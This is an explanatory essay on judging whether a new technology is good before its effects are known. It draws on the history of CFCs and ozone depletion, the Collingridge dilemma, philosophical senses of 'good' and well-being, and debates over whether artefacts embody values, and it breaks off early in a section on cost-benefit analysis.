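# Judging whether a new technology is good before its outcomes are known

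## What is judged, against what, and when

People regularly have to decide whether a new technology is good before they can see what it does. A ministry decides whether to fund it, a regulator whether to permit or restrict it, and a household whether to buy it or wait. Uncertainty is almost part of the definition of an emerging technology. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) compares a dozen earlier accounts of the term and defines it as a technology that is radically new, grows fast, stays coherent over time and may have a considerable impact, most of which still lies in the future. An *ex ante* judgement comes before anyone knows the outcome, and an *ex post* judgement comes after.

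Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, show how much the two can differ. Refrigerators of the 1920s used fluids such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, all poisonous, flammable or explosive. The chemist Edelmann notes that the smallest leak could injure or kill. Around 1930 a team at General Motors under Thomas Midgley found a substitute, a CFC that they sold as Freon. Kettering (1947), Midgley's research chief, described the tests in *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr*. In the last test, animals breathed air in which Freon vapour replaced all the nitrogen, and were unharmed. Midgley filled his lungs with the vapour during a lecture on the discovery and breathed it out over a candle, which went out.

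Production of Freon began in December 1930, and customers bought more than a million pounds of it in 1931, according to Salem Press. Manufacturers then found that CFCs were also an excellent propellant for spray cans. Annual sales of these cans had reached 2.3 billion by 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, puts the output of the two main CFCs at about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 and more than 800,000 in 1974.

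In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning that CFCs could thin the ozone layer, which shields life on land from damaging ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They last for 40 to 150 years and drift slowly up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide, which then reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine to break down more ozone. This cycle can go on for years. When the warning was published, nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. British researchers reported the Antarctic "ozone hole" in 1985, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs in 1987, and measurements confirmed a worldwide thinning only in 1988.

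### When the verdict was wrong

In 1930 nearly everyone who had looked at CFCs thought they were good. As late as 1973 James Lovelock, the British scientist who had traced them through the air as far as Antarctica, wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard". *A Mystery Solved*, from the Lawrence Hall of Science, quotes this and reports that he later found it to be completely wrong. Informed opinion began to change in 1974. The chemistry had been the same throughout, so when the error was made depends on what people were claiming when they called CFCs good.

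Calling CFCs "good" in 1930 may have been a claim about everything they would ever do. If the harm outweighs the benefit, that claim was already false in 1930, although no one could have known it. But the total effect also depended on choices that people had yet to make. Thousands of tonnes sealed inside refrigerators would have done far less damage than billions of spray cans designed to release their contents.

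The total is also not yet final. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. Its head expects full recovery within decades. An ex post verdict therefore needs a date as much as an ex ante one does. Kettering called the compounds "completely nontoxic" after seventeen years of commercial use, when the outcome must have seemed known. This was a fair statement about breathing them, but it was a mistake to infer that they did no harm, because the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also allowed them to reach the stratosphere.

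Calling CFCs "good" may also have been a judgment about the decision to introduce them. A decision should be judged by what the people making it knew and what they could have found out with reasonable effort. By that standard, the 1930 decision was reasonable. The existing refrigerants were killing people, and the animal tests of CFCs were demanding. The basic account of how ozone forms and decays in the stratosphere dates from that same year, and no instrument could yet detect CFCs at a few parts per trillion. The decision to keep filling spray cans with CFCs in 1976 is harder to defend, because the people who made it had read the warning that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer.

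A decision based on a false belief can also have good effects. Midgley's team had enough raw material to make three or four small batches of Freon. The test animals survived only the first, because the rest contained a poisonous impurity. If the team had started with a contaminated batch, they might well have dropped the compound. That decision would have been sensible, even though it rested on the false belief that Freon itself was toxic, and it might have spared the ozone layer.

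The people who develop a technology can also be judged. The New York Times' *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History's Biggest Mistakes* (2023) suggests that Midgley, who developed both CFCs and leaded petrol, may have harmed people and their environment more than any other individual ever has, and that he meant well throughout. But he appears to have taken less care with leaded petrol. Lead was a known poison long before anyone put it in fuel, and Kettering mentions the "much opposition" that Midgley had to overcome in selling it. There was no comparable warning about CFCs.

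Whether failing to foresee a harm is blameworthy is harder to settle. Molina and Rowland needed only four months for their work on CFCs, and they relied almost entirely on published data. Schummer asks whether anyone would have blamed them for not doing this work, and assumes that nearly everyone would say no. He then supposes that skin cancer had risen first and that researchers had traced it to CFCs after years of dispute. In that case, he argues, the public would have asked why nobody had looked earlier, and would have blamed both manufacturers and scientists. Schummer thinks that people who are able to find hazards have a duty to look for them, just as a bystander who can swim has a duty to rescue. He limits this duty in two ways. Research into possible hazards has no natural end, so scientists must start where they suspect serious harm. Hindsight bias can also mislead later moral judgement,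 because a danger can seem obvious once somebody has found it. Chemists before 1974 tended to think that whoever knew a compound's structure knew all that mattered about it. CFCs have very simple structures, and hardly anyone thought of damage to ozone as a property that a compound could have.

### The baseline

Any claim about effects compares two states of the world, one with the technology and one without it. The state without it is the baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the verdict. Take two refrigerators, with invented figures in arbitrary units per year:

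| | Service to the owner | Running cost | Harm to others | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New refrigerator | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Old refrigerator | 90 | 35 | 10 | 45 |

The new refrigerator can correctly be counted as a gain of 30 compared with having no refrigerator, or as a loss of 15 compared with the old model, which it replaces on the market. Buyers will still choose the new model because it is worth 60 to its owner, while the old one is worth 55. If the old model leaked poison and its harm to others were 40 instead of 10, its net value would be 15, and the new model would be better than either alternative.

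The altered figures resemble the situation of refrigeration in 1930, but not that of hair spray, where, Schummer notes, CFC propellants replaced pump sprays, which poisoned nobody. The case for the same compound was therefore strong in one use and weak in another, even without considering how much ozone each kilogram destroys. In December 1978, the United States banned CFCs in "nonessential" aerosols but not in refrigerators.

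The baseline for a judgment can also change. Hydrofluorocarbons look good beside the CFCs they replaced because they do not destroy ozone. But some of them trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, as Wang (2026) reports for the Xinhua news agency in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, and governments have since agreed to phase those down as well.

People often leave the baseline out of public arguments about technology. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) criticizes European innovation policy for counting the gross number of jobs a technology brings. The relevant figure would be how many more or fewer jobs it brings than the same money would have created elsewhere. The right baseline for a decision is what would happen if it went the other way, which may differ from the present situation. The old product might improve, or a competitor might launch the new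 one anyway.

The comparison therefore has to specify exactly what is absent from the world without the technology. It could be the invention, the deployment, or only the early date. The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts began making CFCs in 1891, but he filed no patent and saw no commercial use for them, and they did no significant good or harm for forty years. Their deployment began with Midgley. To see the effect of an early date, suppose that a device is worth 10 units a year more than what it replaces, and that a rival would have launched the same device five years later. The first firm's launch then adds 50 units, however many decades the device stays in use. People often praise or blame inventors for a technology's effects over its whole life.

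Introducing a technology early can also affect how much harm it does, because the date determines how much else people know when the effects arrive. If mass production of CFCs had begun in 1950 and chemists had still thought to investigate in 1974, the same warning would have come when the industry was smaller and less of the gas was already rising through the atmosphere.

### The Collingridge dilemma

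The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that control is difficult because, while a technology is young and still open to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences to warrant" stepping in, and once people can see those consequences, "control has become costly and slow". By the time people have the information that would justify changing a technology, they have lost much of their power to change it.

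Collingridge's wording is more careful than most summaries of it. He wrote that too little can be known early to *warrant* control, which allows that something can be known. Sollie's *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him more fully as saying that late control is difficult "and not rarely impossible", which leaves room for cases where it succeeds.

The loss of power comes from what Collingridge called entrenchment. As a technology spreads, other technologies adapt to it and depend on it, until it keeps to its path "like a train on a track" (Liebert and Schmidt 2010, *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*). Economists writing about lock-in add several mechanisms. A firm that has paid for a large plant can make each further unit cheaply, so a newcomer starts with a cost disadvantage. Engineers get better at the established design through practice. Buyers and investors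 expect it to last and plan accordingly. Some products also become more useful as more people own compatible ones.

Genus and Stirling highlight parts of Collingridge's account that later writers tend to skip. He measured controllability by "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision has proved mistaken. This cost is high for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. To be safe, planners assume high growth in demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast appears to have been right. Competition can have a similar effect when every firm races to perfect the same design and none explores alternatives.

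CFCs fit this pattern fairly well. By the 1970s they were in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, solvents and fire extinguishers. Manufacturers set up a committee to dispute the Molina–Rowland model at every step. When the United Nations called for a convention in 1981, the strongest objections came from Japan and several West European countries, where firms had recently built CFC plants. The gas already released caused a further delay that no agreement could shorten.

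### Whether it is a true dilemma

In a strict dilemma, every available option is unacceptable. Collingridge's problem is a strict dilemma only if people never know enough to act while they can still do so without too much expense or difficulty. Sollie argues that it is "not a dilemma after all". Critics can challenge it by pointing either to effects that people could foresee or to entrenched systems that people changed.

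The record of foresight is mixed. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes cases in which inaction led to costs that nobody could have foreseen, and others in which authorities had the information but plainly ignored early and even "loud and late" warnings. Collingridge himself acknowledged that experience with similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes when they know little about the particular technology. The case of CFCs shows the limits of this. Factories produced these very stable gases in bulk, so an obvious question was where they all went. Lovelock asked it, found that they were accumulating in the air, and still saw no danger.

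Liebert and Schmidt question three assumptions behind Collingridge's dilemma. The first is that a technology passes through an early phase and then a late one, which Collingridge never defined precisely. The second is that the only knowledge that counts is factual prediction of consequences. The third is that control comes from politicians and regulators, not from the researchers themselves. If these assumptions are wrong, much can be done at the start, because people can examine the purposes of a research programme long before they can see its consequences. This is a reasonable point about research with a questionable aim, but it would not have helped in 1930, when the aim was to stop refrigerators from killing their owners.

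The power half, the claim that a technology is hard to change once it is established, has clearer counterexamples. Pearson (2016) concludes that lock-in in energy systems can be overcome, though usually only through deliberate action by firms or governments. CFCs are probably the best example. The United States banned most CFC spray cans little more than four years after the first press reports, while the damage to the ozone layer was still only a prediction, and the Montreal Protocol has since ended almost all production of ozone-depleting substances.

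A defender of Collingridge can accept every one of these examples. "Costly and slow" is a fair description of a process that took thirteen years to get from the warning to a treaty and will take most of a century to restore the ozone layer. The objection does show, though, that control need not always be difficult by the time a technology's harms are known. Knowledge of a technology and the difficulty of controlling it both tend to rise as it spreads, but at different rates, even for different uses of one compound. Collingridge's own remedy was to favour technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, and by that test the spray can was a much easier case than the refrigerator. Spray can makers could go back to pumps, while refrigerator makers could only have gone back to ammonia and sulphur dioxide until somebody developed a better substitute.

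## What "good" means when it is said of a technology

Collingridge's advice to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct assumes that people will recognize a mistake. They did with CFCs, because hardly anyone wants more ultraviolet light at ground level. In harder cases, two people can agree on every effect of a device and still disagree about whether it is good. Sometimes they only seem to disagree, because they mean different things by "good". But some disagreements remain after both have explained what they mean.

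### Four senses of "good"

The philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" works differently from an adjective such as "red". Suppose one observer is colour-blind but can see that a distant object is a car, and another can see only that it is red. Between them they know it is a red car. But no one could learn that something is a good car by combining one report that it is a car with another that it is good. Geach called adjectives like this *attributive*. "Big" is also attributive, since a big flea is an animal but not a big animal. The standard for an attributive adjective depends on the noun, so one must know what cars are for before judging whether a car is good.

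Geach's point applies most directly to things that are *good of their kind*. Freon was a good refrigerant in 1930 because it carried heat out of a cabinet without poisoning or burning anyone, and by that standard it was still a good refrigerant after 1974. A land mine that reliably explodes underfoot is a good land mine, and a person can call it that without wanting anyone to lay it. In *Assessing Value-Laden Technology*, Niiniluoto (2024) calls an artefact's ability to fulfil its intended function "instrumental goodness" and makes this the special responsibility of engineers. It is only one of his seven dimensions for assessing a technology, along with profit, beauty, the health of users, the health of nature, ethics and social impact.

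Some nouns, including "event" in Geach's view, supply no standard for calling a thing good or bad. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good or bad act by his killers, but Geach saw no sense in asking whether it was a good or bad event. "Technology" supplies almost no standard either, because technology in general has no particular function, as a refrigerator does. The question "Is this a good technology?" is therefore incomplete until someone says what kind of goodness they mean.

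The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Goodness and Advice* (2001) that whatever is good is good *in a way*. It may be good at something, good to use for some purpose, or *good for someone*. Morrow's *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* (2013) takes the example of the mechanical tomato harvester from the political theorist Langdon Winner. The harvester was good for some growers and bad for others, so a large farmer who called it good and a small farmer who called it bad could both have been right. It cut costs for farmers who grew enough tomatoes to justify buying one. Their lower prices brought down the market price, and small farmers then had to pick more tomatoes by hand to earn the same money.

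A thing can also be *good as a means* to an end without being good of its kind, as when a blunt chisel makes an excellent doorstop. The philosophers Van de Poel and Kroes suggest in *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014) that this sort of goodness may not be a value. A sharp knife gives people a reason to use it only if they have a reason to cut something. In their view, merely wanting to cut something is not such a reason, and any value in the cutting comes from its purpose.

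A ministry usually wants to know whether a technology is *good overall*, meaning that the world is better with it than without it once everyone's gains and losses are counted. Thomson denied that anything is good in this unqualified way. She was arguing against consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever brings about the most good. That view needs a sense of "good" that applies to whole outcomes. Her opponents reply that everybody understands the remark that it would have been better if a certain epidemic had never happened, even though the remark doesn't say what kind of thing would have been better or for whom.

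Officials can judge technologies without settling this dispute. Someone who accepts Thomson's view can still ask whom the harvester benefits, whom it harms and by how much, and whether the gains justify the losses. But they need a rule for combining the answers, and choosing that rule is a moral decision. One such rule, net social benefit, adds up everyone's benefits and costs on a common scale, usually money.

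### Defining "good" by an index

A tempting shortcut is to define a good technology as one that raises some measurable quantity, such as national income or life expectancy. The classic objection is the open question argument in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Applied to an index, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "raises the index".
2. Then the question "This technology raises the index, but is it good?" means the same as "This technology raises the index, but does it raise the index?"
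3. The second question is closed, because anyone who understands it already knows the answer.
4. The first question is open, because a person can understand every word of it and still wonder.
5. So the two questions differ in meaning, and "good" does not mean "raises the index".

Moore used the argument against definitions of "good" as "pleasant" or as "what we desire to desire". He thought it defeated any definition in terms of natural properties, and concluded that goodness, though objective, cannot be analysed into anything else.

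The main reply depends on the difference between what a word means and what it refers to. For most of history nobody knew that water is H₂O, and people who understand the word "water" can still wonder whether it is. An open question therefore proves at most that two expressions differ in meaning. Goodness might still be the same thing as some measurable property, and people might discover this by investigation, as chemists did with water. A second reply is that even a correct definition can surprise people. Most people use words for years without being able to define them, so their sense that a question is open is weak evidence about meaning.

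Neither reply is much help to an official who simply defines good technology as whatever raises national income. Chemists had to show that water is H₂O, and the official would similarly have to show that raising income is what makes a technology good. Evidence that a technology raises income doesn't show this. Such definitions also fail to account for some disagreements. Suppose one ministry uses "good" to mean "raises income", another uses it to mean "lengthens lives", and they argue over a machine that does the first but not the second. By their own definitions both ministries are right and have nothing to argue about, yet they plainly disagree about whether the machine is worth having. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a similar difficulty for the comparison with water in the early 1990s.

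Moore's argument is compatible with using an index as an instrument. A thermometer is useful even though "temperature" does not mean the height of a column of mercury. People can tell when it is faulty by comparing its readings with other signs of heat. If they defined temperature as whatever the thermometer read, they could never find a reading wrong. Similarly, if "good" had meant "neither toxic nor flammable" when said of an industrial gas, Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer would not have counted against calling CFCs good.

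### Three theories of well-being

Most people who ask whether a technology is good overall are thinking largely of its effects on well-being, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) divides theories of well-being into three groups that most philosophers still use.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. A long or intense pleasure counts for more than a short or mild one, and something can make a person's life better or worse only by changing their experience. On this theory, a refrigerator is good for its owner because it makes meals more enjoyable and food poisoning less frequent.

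Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. What they want has to happen, but they need not feel satisfied or even find out. Parfit imagines meeting a seriously ill stranger and wanting the stranger to recover. If the stranger does recover, years later and without Parfit's knowledge, it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone better. Most desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's own life. Many also count only the desires that a person would have if well informed. This excludes the desire for thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug that patients wanted because they did not know about its disastrous side effects.

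Another of Parfit's cases matters more for technology, because many products create the desires they satisfy. He imagines offering someone an addictive drug with a free supply for life. The person will wake every morning with a very strong desire for an injection and will be able to satisfy it at once. The injection gives no pleasure, and the desire is not painful unless it goes unmet. Hardly anyone believes this person would be far better off for accepting, but that would follow if well-being were the sum of satisfied desires. Parfit suggests counting only a person's desires about their life as a whole, and most people would rather not live as addicts, even with a guaranteed supply.

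Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists typically include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and often pleasure. The theory easily explains why the drug adds nothing to a life. But somebody has to write the list and decide how much each item counts, and the theory can imply that life is going well for a person who cares about nothing on the list. Brey (2018) applies a similar method to whole societies. He proposes five values that define a good society, and judges a technology by whether its impacts help or hinder their realisation.

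The three theories often agree. A refrigerator that no longer leaks poison spares its owners pain, gives them something they want and protects their health. The theories disagree about technologies that change a person's experience without changing the rest of that person's life.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick described an extreme example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The user of his experience machine floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain. Neuropsychologists stimulate the brain so that the user has the experience of writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. The user chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While in the tank, the user believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside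 to look after others. Nozick sets aside the question of who would run the machines.

Nozick stipulates everything the machine does, so there is nothing to forecast, but theorists still disagree about whether it is good for the user. A hedonist should approve of it as long as the library offers a better balance of pleasure over pain than ordinary life. An objective list theorist will point out that the user has no friends in the tank and achieves nothing there, and will probably conclude that the pleasure does not make up for this. For a desire theorist, the answer depends on what the user wants. A woman who wants to write a great novel will not get her wish, however sure she is that she has written one, but a man who wants only to enjoy himself will.

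Nozick expected people to refuse the machine. He thought they want to do things, not merely to have the experience of doing them, and that they want to be a certain sort of person. He wrote that someone floating in a tank is "an indeterminate blob". He also thought the machine would limit them to a reality no deeper than people can construct.

Hedonists can reply that people refuse because they are attached to the lives they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave it. Roughly half wanted to stay when they were told nothing about their lives outside, and most did when they were told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. This weakens Nozick's case against hedonism, since people who cared above all about living in the real world should have chosen to leave.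 But roughly half of the students who were told nothing about life outside were willing to give up a familiar and convincing life, and a hedonist has to attribute that to curiosity or a mistake.

A ministry could therefore know everything the machine would ever do to its users and still not know whether to permit it. To decide, the ministry would need an argument about well-being, which it could make just as well before anyone built the machine.

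### The case for value-neutrality

Another dispute is whether a technology can itself be good or whether only its uses can. A person can use the same knife to murder someone or to peel an orange for someone who is starving. According to the value-neutrality thesis, the knife itself is neither good nor bad, and only the ways people use it can be. The American National Rifle Association's slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is the best-known expression of this view.

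Pitt, an American pragmatist, gives the fullest defence of the thesis in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014). He understands a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act, so an object such as a brick cannot have values. His example is the low overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, near New York. Winner had argued that the planner Robert Moses made them too low for buses in order to keep black people, few of whom owned cars, away from the beaches. Historians dispute this, but Pitt argues that it would not matter even if it were true. He asks his opponents to point to the racism on the blueprint. They can point to the height of the overpass, but this is one number among many, and nothing on the drawing marks it as a value. And if bus makers had responded by selling lower buses, the same bridges would have let everyone through.

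Pitt also argues that the same object can mean different things to different people. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player may see it as a step towards a professional career. This makes it hard to say whose values the stadium contains, if it contains any.

He relies more on a weaker claim, that even if artefacts could embody values, each product would embody so many that calling it value-laden would be uninformative. Designers, managers, manufacturers and marketers all make decisions about a product, and each of them brings values to it. He also worries that people who blame a machine may excuse whoever chose to use it.

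Someone who holds the thesis can still support strict gun laws because of what people predictably do with guns. The thesis is also convincing for objects with many uses, such as knives.

### Values in the design

Van de Poel and Kroes argue that an artefact embodies a value if its designed properties can contribute to that value under suitable conditions, and can do so because somebody designed it for that purpose. One of their examples is a sea dike, whose function is to protect people from floods. Engineers and lawmakers write the requirements for dikes in terms of safety, so it is hard to separate what a dike does from the value it serves. This is easier with a knife, because its function is to cut, and whether the cutting promotes anyone's health or survival depends on what people do with it. A pacemaker so badly made that it was more likely to kill its wearer than to save him would not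 embody the value of saving lives, even if its designers meant it to.

Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish the value that designers intend an artefact to have, the value it embodies and the value people realise by using it. The realised value can differ from the embodied one. For example, speed bumps embody traffic safety, but on a racetrack people might use them to test drivers' skill.

The contrast between dike and knife depends partly on how one describes the dike. If its function is described as holding back water, which people use to keep themselves safe, the dike looks much like the knife. The best reason to say instead that its function is to keep people safe is that the legal standards are public evidence of what the dike is for.

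In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), Miller objects to Pitt's demand that people be able to find the values in an artefact. Some designs work because hardly anyone notices what they do. High bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping on it, but passers-by take them for armrests. Miller argues that an artefact embodies a value when one of its functions is value-laden, performing that function well requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. An inspector could apply this test before any bench is installed. The test's weak point is the last condition, because a manufacturer can nearly always suggest another justification. The historical dispute about Moses, for example, is partly about whether he had other reasons for building his bridges low.

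Miller responds to the charge that talk of values in artefacts is trivial by arguing that physical structures last longer than opinions. Public attitudes to race in America have changed enormously since Moses's day, but the bridges are still low. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it. These are physical examples of Collingridge's entrenchment. They give us a good reason to care about designs early, but Pitt could accept all of this, because the fact that an effect lasts for decades does not prove that the structure contains a value.

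Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller's conclusion but thinks his arguments fail. An investigator can find the bench's bars even if most people overlook them, so the bench is no counterexample to Pitt's demand. Pitt's real mistake, according to Heyndels, is to treat artefacts as mere physical objects. A physicist can give the mass and shape of a hammer, but that description doesn't imply that the hammer is broken. Knowing that requires knowing what the hammer is for. Functions are as much a part of artefacts as bricks are, and researchers regularly discover them. Historians search archives for a planner's intentions, and sociologists discover what objects do for a community whose members have never thought about it. If the function they find is to keep poor people out, they have also found the value.

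Heyndels distinguishes several kinds of function, and they differ in how early anyone could discover them:

| Function | Example | When people could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended by the designer | A dike protects people from floods | Before construction, from the plans |
| Intended by later users | People use dynamite to kill, which Nobel probably did not intend | Once users adopt it, unless somebody predicts it |
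| Unintended, but helps to keep the object in use | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity | After long use and study |
| Unintended contribution to a wider system | A camera tracks white faces but not black ones | Before sale, if somebody tests it on varied faces |

A technology's plans show only the function its designer intended. The HP camera that caused a scandal in 2009 is the most instructive case for judging a technology in advance. Its makers may not have meant any harm, so a search for bad intentions might have found nothing, but a simple test would have exposed the fault.

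### Doubts about embodied values

Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, also rejects the neutrality thesis, but he doubts that designers' intentions determine which values an artefact embodies. Following the philosopher Michael Klenk, he makes two objections to van de Poel and Kroes. The first is that nobody can change a past intention, so an artefact's value could never change, even if everyone came to use it for a new purpose. The second is that intentions are hard to discover. Two engineers could make physically identical objects for different reasons, and the objects would then embody different values that no examination of them could reveal. Tollon adds that if intentions matter so much, the values seem to be in the designers' heads, which is close to what Pitt says.

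Heyndels answers the first objection by counting later users' intentions as well as the designer's. If most people come to use a harmful device for good ends, its value can change. This is plausible, but it makes the verdict depend on use again, and nobody knows at launch how a technology will be used.

Klenk's own solution relies on *affordances*, a term from ecological psychology for the actions that an object makes possible or likely for a particular creature. A desk, for example, affords writing to an adult and shelter to an animal. On this view, an artefact has value because of the actions it helps bring about. Tollon adds that affordances differ in strength. An AK-47 and a small handgun both afford killing, but the rifle affords it more strongly. Affordances also depend on the user's concerns, so the same path can be just a way out of the forest for one walker and the way home for another.

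Judging a technology by its affordances removes the need to know what its designers intended. But even if affordances are called properties of the object, an inspector can't identify them from the design alone. The inspector also needs facts about the people who will use the device, and an experiment or a forecast to estimate how strongly it will tempt them.

### Technologies that change the cost of acting badly

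Morrow frames neutrality in terms of who is responsible for bad results rather than where values are. In his version of the neutrality thesis, an invention can do more harm than good only if its users have vicious preferences, meaning ones that deserve condemnation, or do not know what they are doing. The argument is that an invention affects the world only through people who use it or react to its possible use. If they knowingly bring about a bad result, they wanted something bad, and if they do so unknowingly, their ignorance is to blame. Even the Nazi gas chambers could be neutral by this definition, because nobody would have built them without vicious people.

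He begins his counterargument by observing that inventions reduce the money, time or effort needed to reach some goals. He imagines a theatre lover called Iris, who lives three hours from New York. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Broadway show is worth 10 to her, a local show is worth 6, and each hour of travel subtracts 1. The six-hour round trip reduces Broadway's value to 4, so she sees the local show. A fast train then cuts the journey to one hour each way, which raises Broadway's value to 8, and she goes. The train has changed what she does without changing her preferences.

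A fall in cost can also lead decent people to a result that is bad for all of them. Morrow's main example is industrial fishing. Suppose ten boats share a stock of fish, again with invented figures. A boat that fishes harder earns an extra 2 units but does 5 units of damage to future catches, which the ten boats share at 0.5 each. With old equipment, the extra work costs 3, so a boat would lose 1.5 by fishing harder, and none does. New equipment cuts the cost of the work to 0.5, so each boat now gains 1 by fishing harder, whatever the others do. When all ten do it, each earns 2, pays 0.5 for the work and loses 5 to the damage, leaving it 3.5 worse off than before the equipment arrived.

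Television is his example of how this can happen to one person alone. Suppose that an evening of music practice is worth 1 tonight and 6 in later years, and that a man gives later benefits only a quarter of their true weight. Practice then seems worth 2.5 to him. If the best alternative is a card game worth 2, he practises. Once he owns a television that offers 3 tonight, he watches it and gives up practice worth 7, though he is no worse a person than before.

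John Danaher, writing in 2017 for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, questions whether these people are blameless. A fisherman who knows he is helping to destroy the stock seems to deserve some censure. The figures above support Danaher, since a boat that held back would lose only 1 and would spare the other nine a total of 4.5. Morrow considers a harder case, in which the others are already catching more than the stock can replace, so one boat's restraint costs its owner money and saves nothing. He thinks the owner is not morally obliged to make that sacrifice. He also argues that mild selfishness and impatience are so common that designers should treat them as part of the conditions in which a technology will operate. Similarly, it would be perverse to say that the only thing wrong with a toxic insecticide is that people are susceptible to it.

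Morrow's argument is persuasive as an account of what technologies do, even if Danaher is right about blame. Whether or not the fishermen deserve blame, anyone who knew the costs and assumed ordinary motives could have predicted the overfishing. The same is true of good effects. Danaher notes that cheap monitoring makes agreements easier to enforce, and in this case that could save the fish. But Pitt could accept all of this and still deny that a fishing net contains any values, because his thesis is about what an artefact contains, while Morrow's is about who or what accounts for its effects.

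### Inspecting a design and forecasting its use

If only the uses of a technology can be good or bad, any judgment before launch is a prediction of what people will do with it. But if designs carry values, people can judge a technology partly by examining its design. How much they can judge this way varies a great deal. They can condemn a furnace built for mass murder before it is used, and anyone who already objects to driving homeless people away can do the same for a bench with bars that stop people from lying down.

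Midgley's team designed Freon, a CFC, to be safe, and it did make refrigerators safer. It therefore met both of van de Poel and Kroes's conditions for embodying a value, which are that the technology is designed for that value and that using it promotes that value. An inspector in 1930 would have been right to conclude that Freon embodied safety. Nobody designed it to damage the ozone layer. An inspector of spray cans could have seen that the propellant escaped into the air, but not that this mattered. Inspection can reveal what a design is meant to do and some of what it will do, but the inspector has to know already which of these effects are harmful.

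The two positions are closer in practice than in theory. A follower of Pitt who has to forecast use will start with the design, because the design determines which uses are easy. An opponent who finds a value in the design still has to ask whether people will use the technology in a way that achieves it. Morrow doubts that anyone can predict the long-run effects of most inventions, but he thinks that people can often tell which of several designs will work out best. He imagines an online service with information about political candidates. If it takes time and expertise to use, lobby groups will use it but ordinary voters will not. If it is easy, some voters will use it too. Anyone who thinks that better-informed voters lead to better government can prefer the easy version without knowing how much good or harm either version will do. This still requires a forecast, but only of the difference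 between the two designs, so errors about anything that affects both equally cancel out.

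## Putting a money value on a new technology

To decide whether a technology is good overall, a ministry has to compare effects as different as fresher food and skin cancer. Cost-benefit analysis compares them in money. The analyst lists the technology's effects, puts a price on each, marks down the future ones and adds up the results. A positive total means the benefits exceed the costs. Each step involves choices that can turn a positive total into a negative one, and some of these choices are moral.

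### Listing and pricing the effects

Governments have long used cost-benefit analysis for roads and power stations. *Exploring Cost-Benefit Analysis of Research, Development and Innovation Infrastructures* (Florio, Forte and colleagues, 2016) extended it to research facilities such as particle accelerators, which officials must approve or reject before anyone knows what the research will find. The analyst lists only differences from the baseline, here a world without the facility, and goes through the affected groups one by one, from firms and scientists to taxpayers, to avoid omitting a benefit or counting it twice. Wages are a cost because an engineer who works on the accelerator is not working on something else. Jobs bring a benefit only if the people who fill them would otherwise have produced less, so the jobs that politicians promise from a new technology are mostly a cost.

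The list of costs and benefits also depends on whose gains and losses count. Under American guidance from 2003, federal agencies should focus on citizens and residents of the United States and report effects abroad separately, as Cordes (2026) notes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. An analysis of CFCs that followed this guidance would have separated out the harm from ozone loss to people outside the United States, who are most of the world's population.

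Analysts usually value a benefit by people's *willingness to pay*, the most they would give to get it. This works even for benefits that aren't sold. Suppose that 100,000 households would each pay $50 a year for a refrigerator that lowers their yearly risk of a fatal leak by 1 in 100,000. Each year, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one death on average, so the analyst values preventing a death at $5 million.

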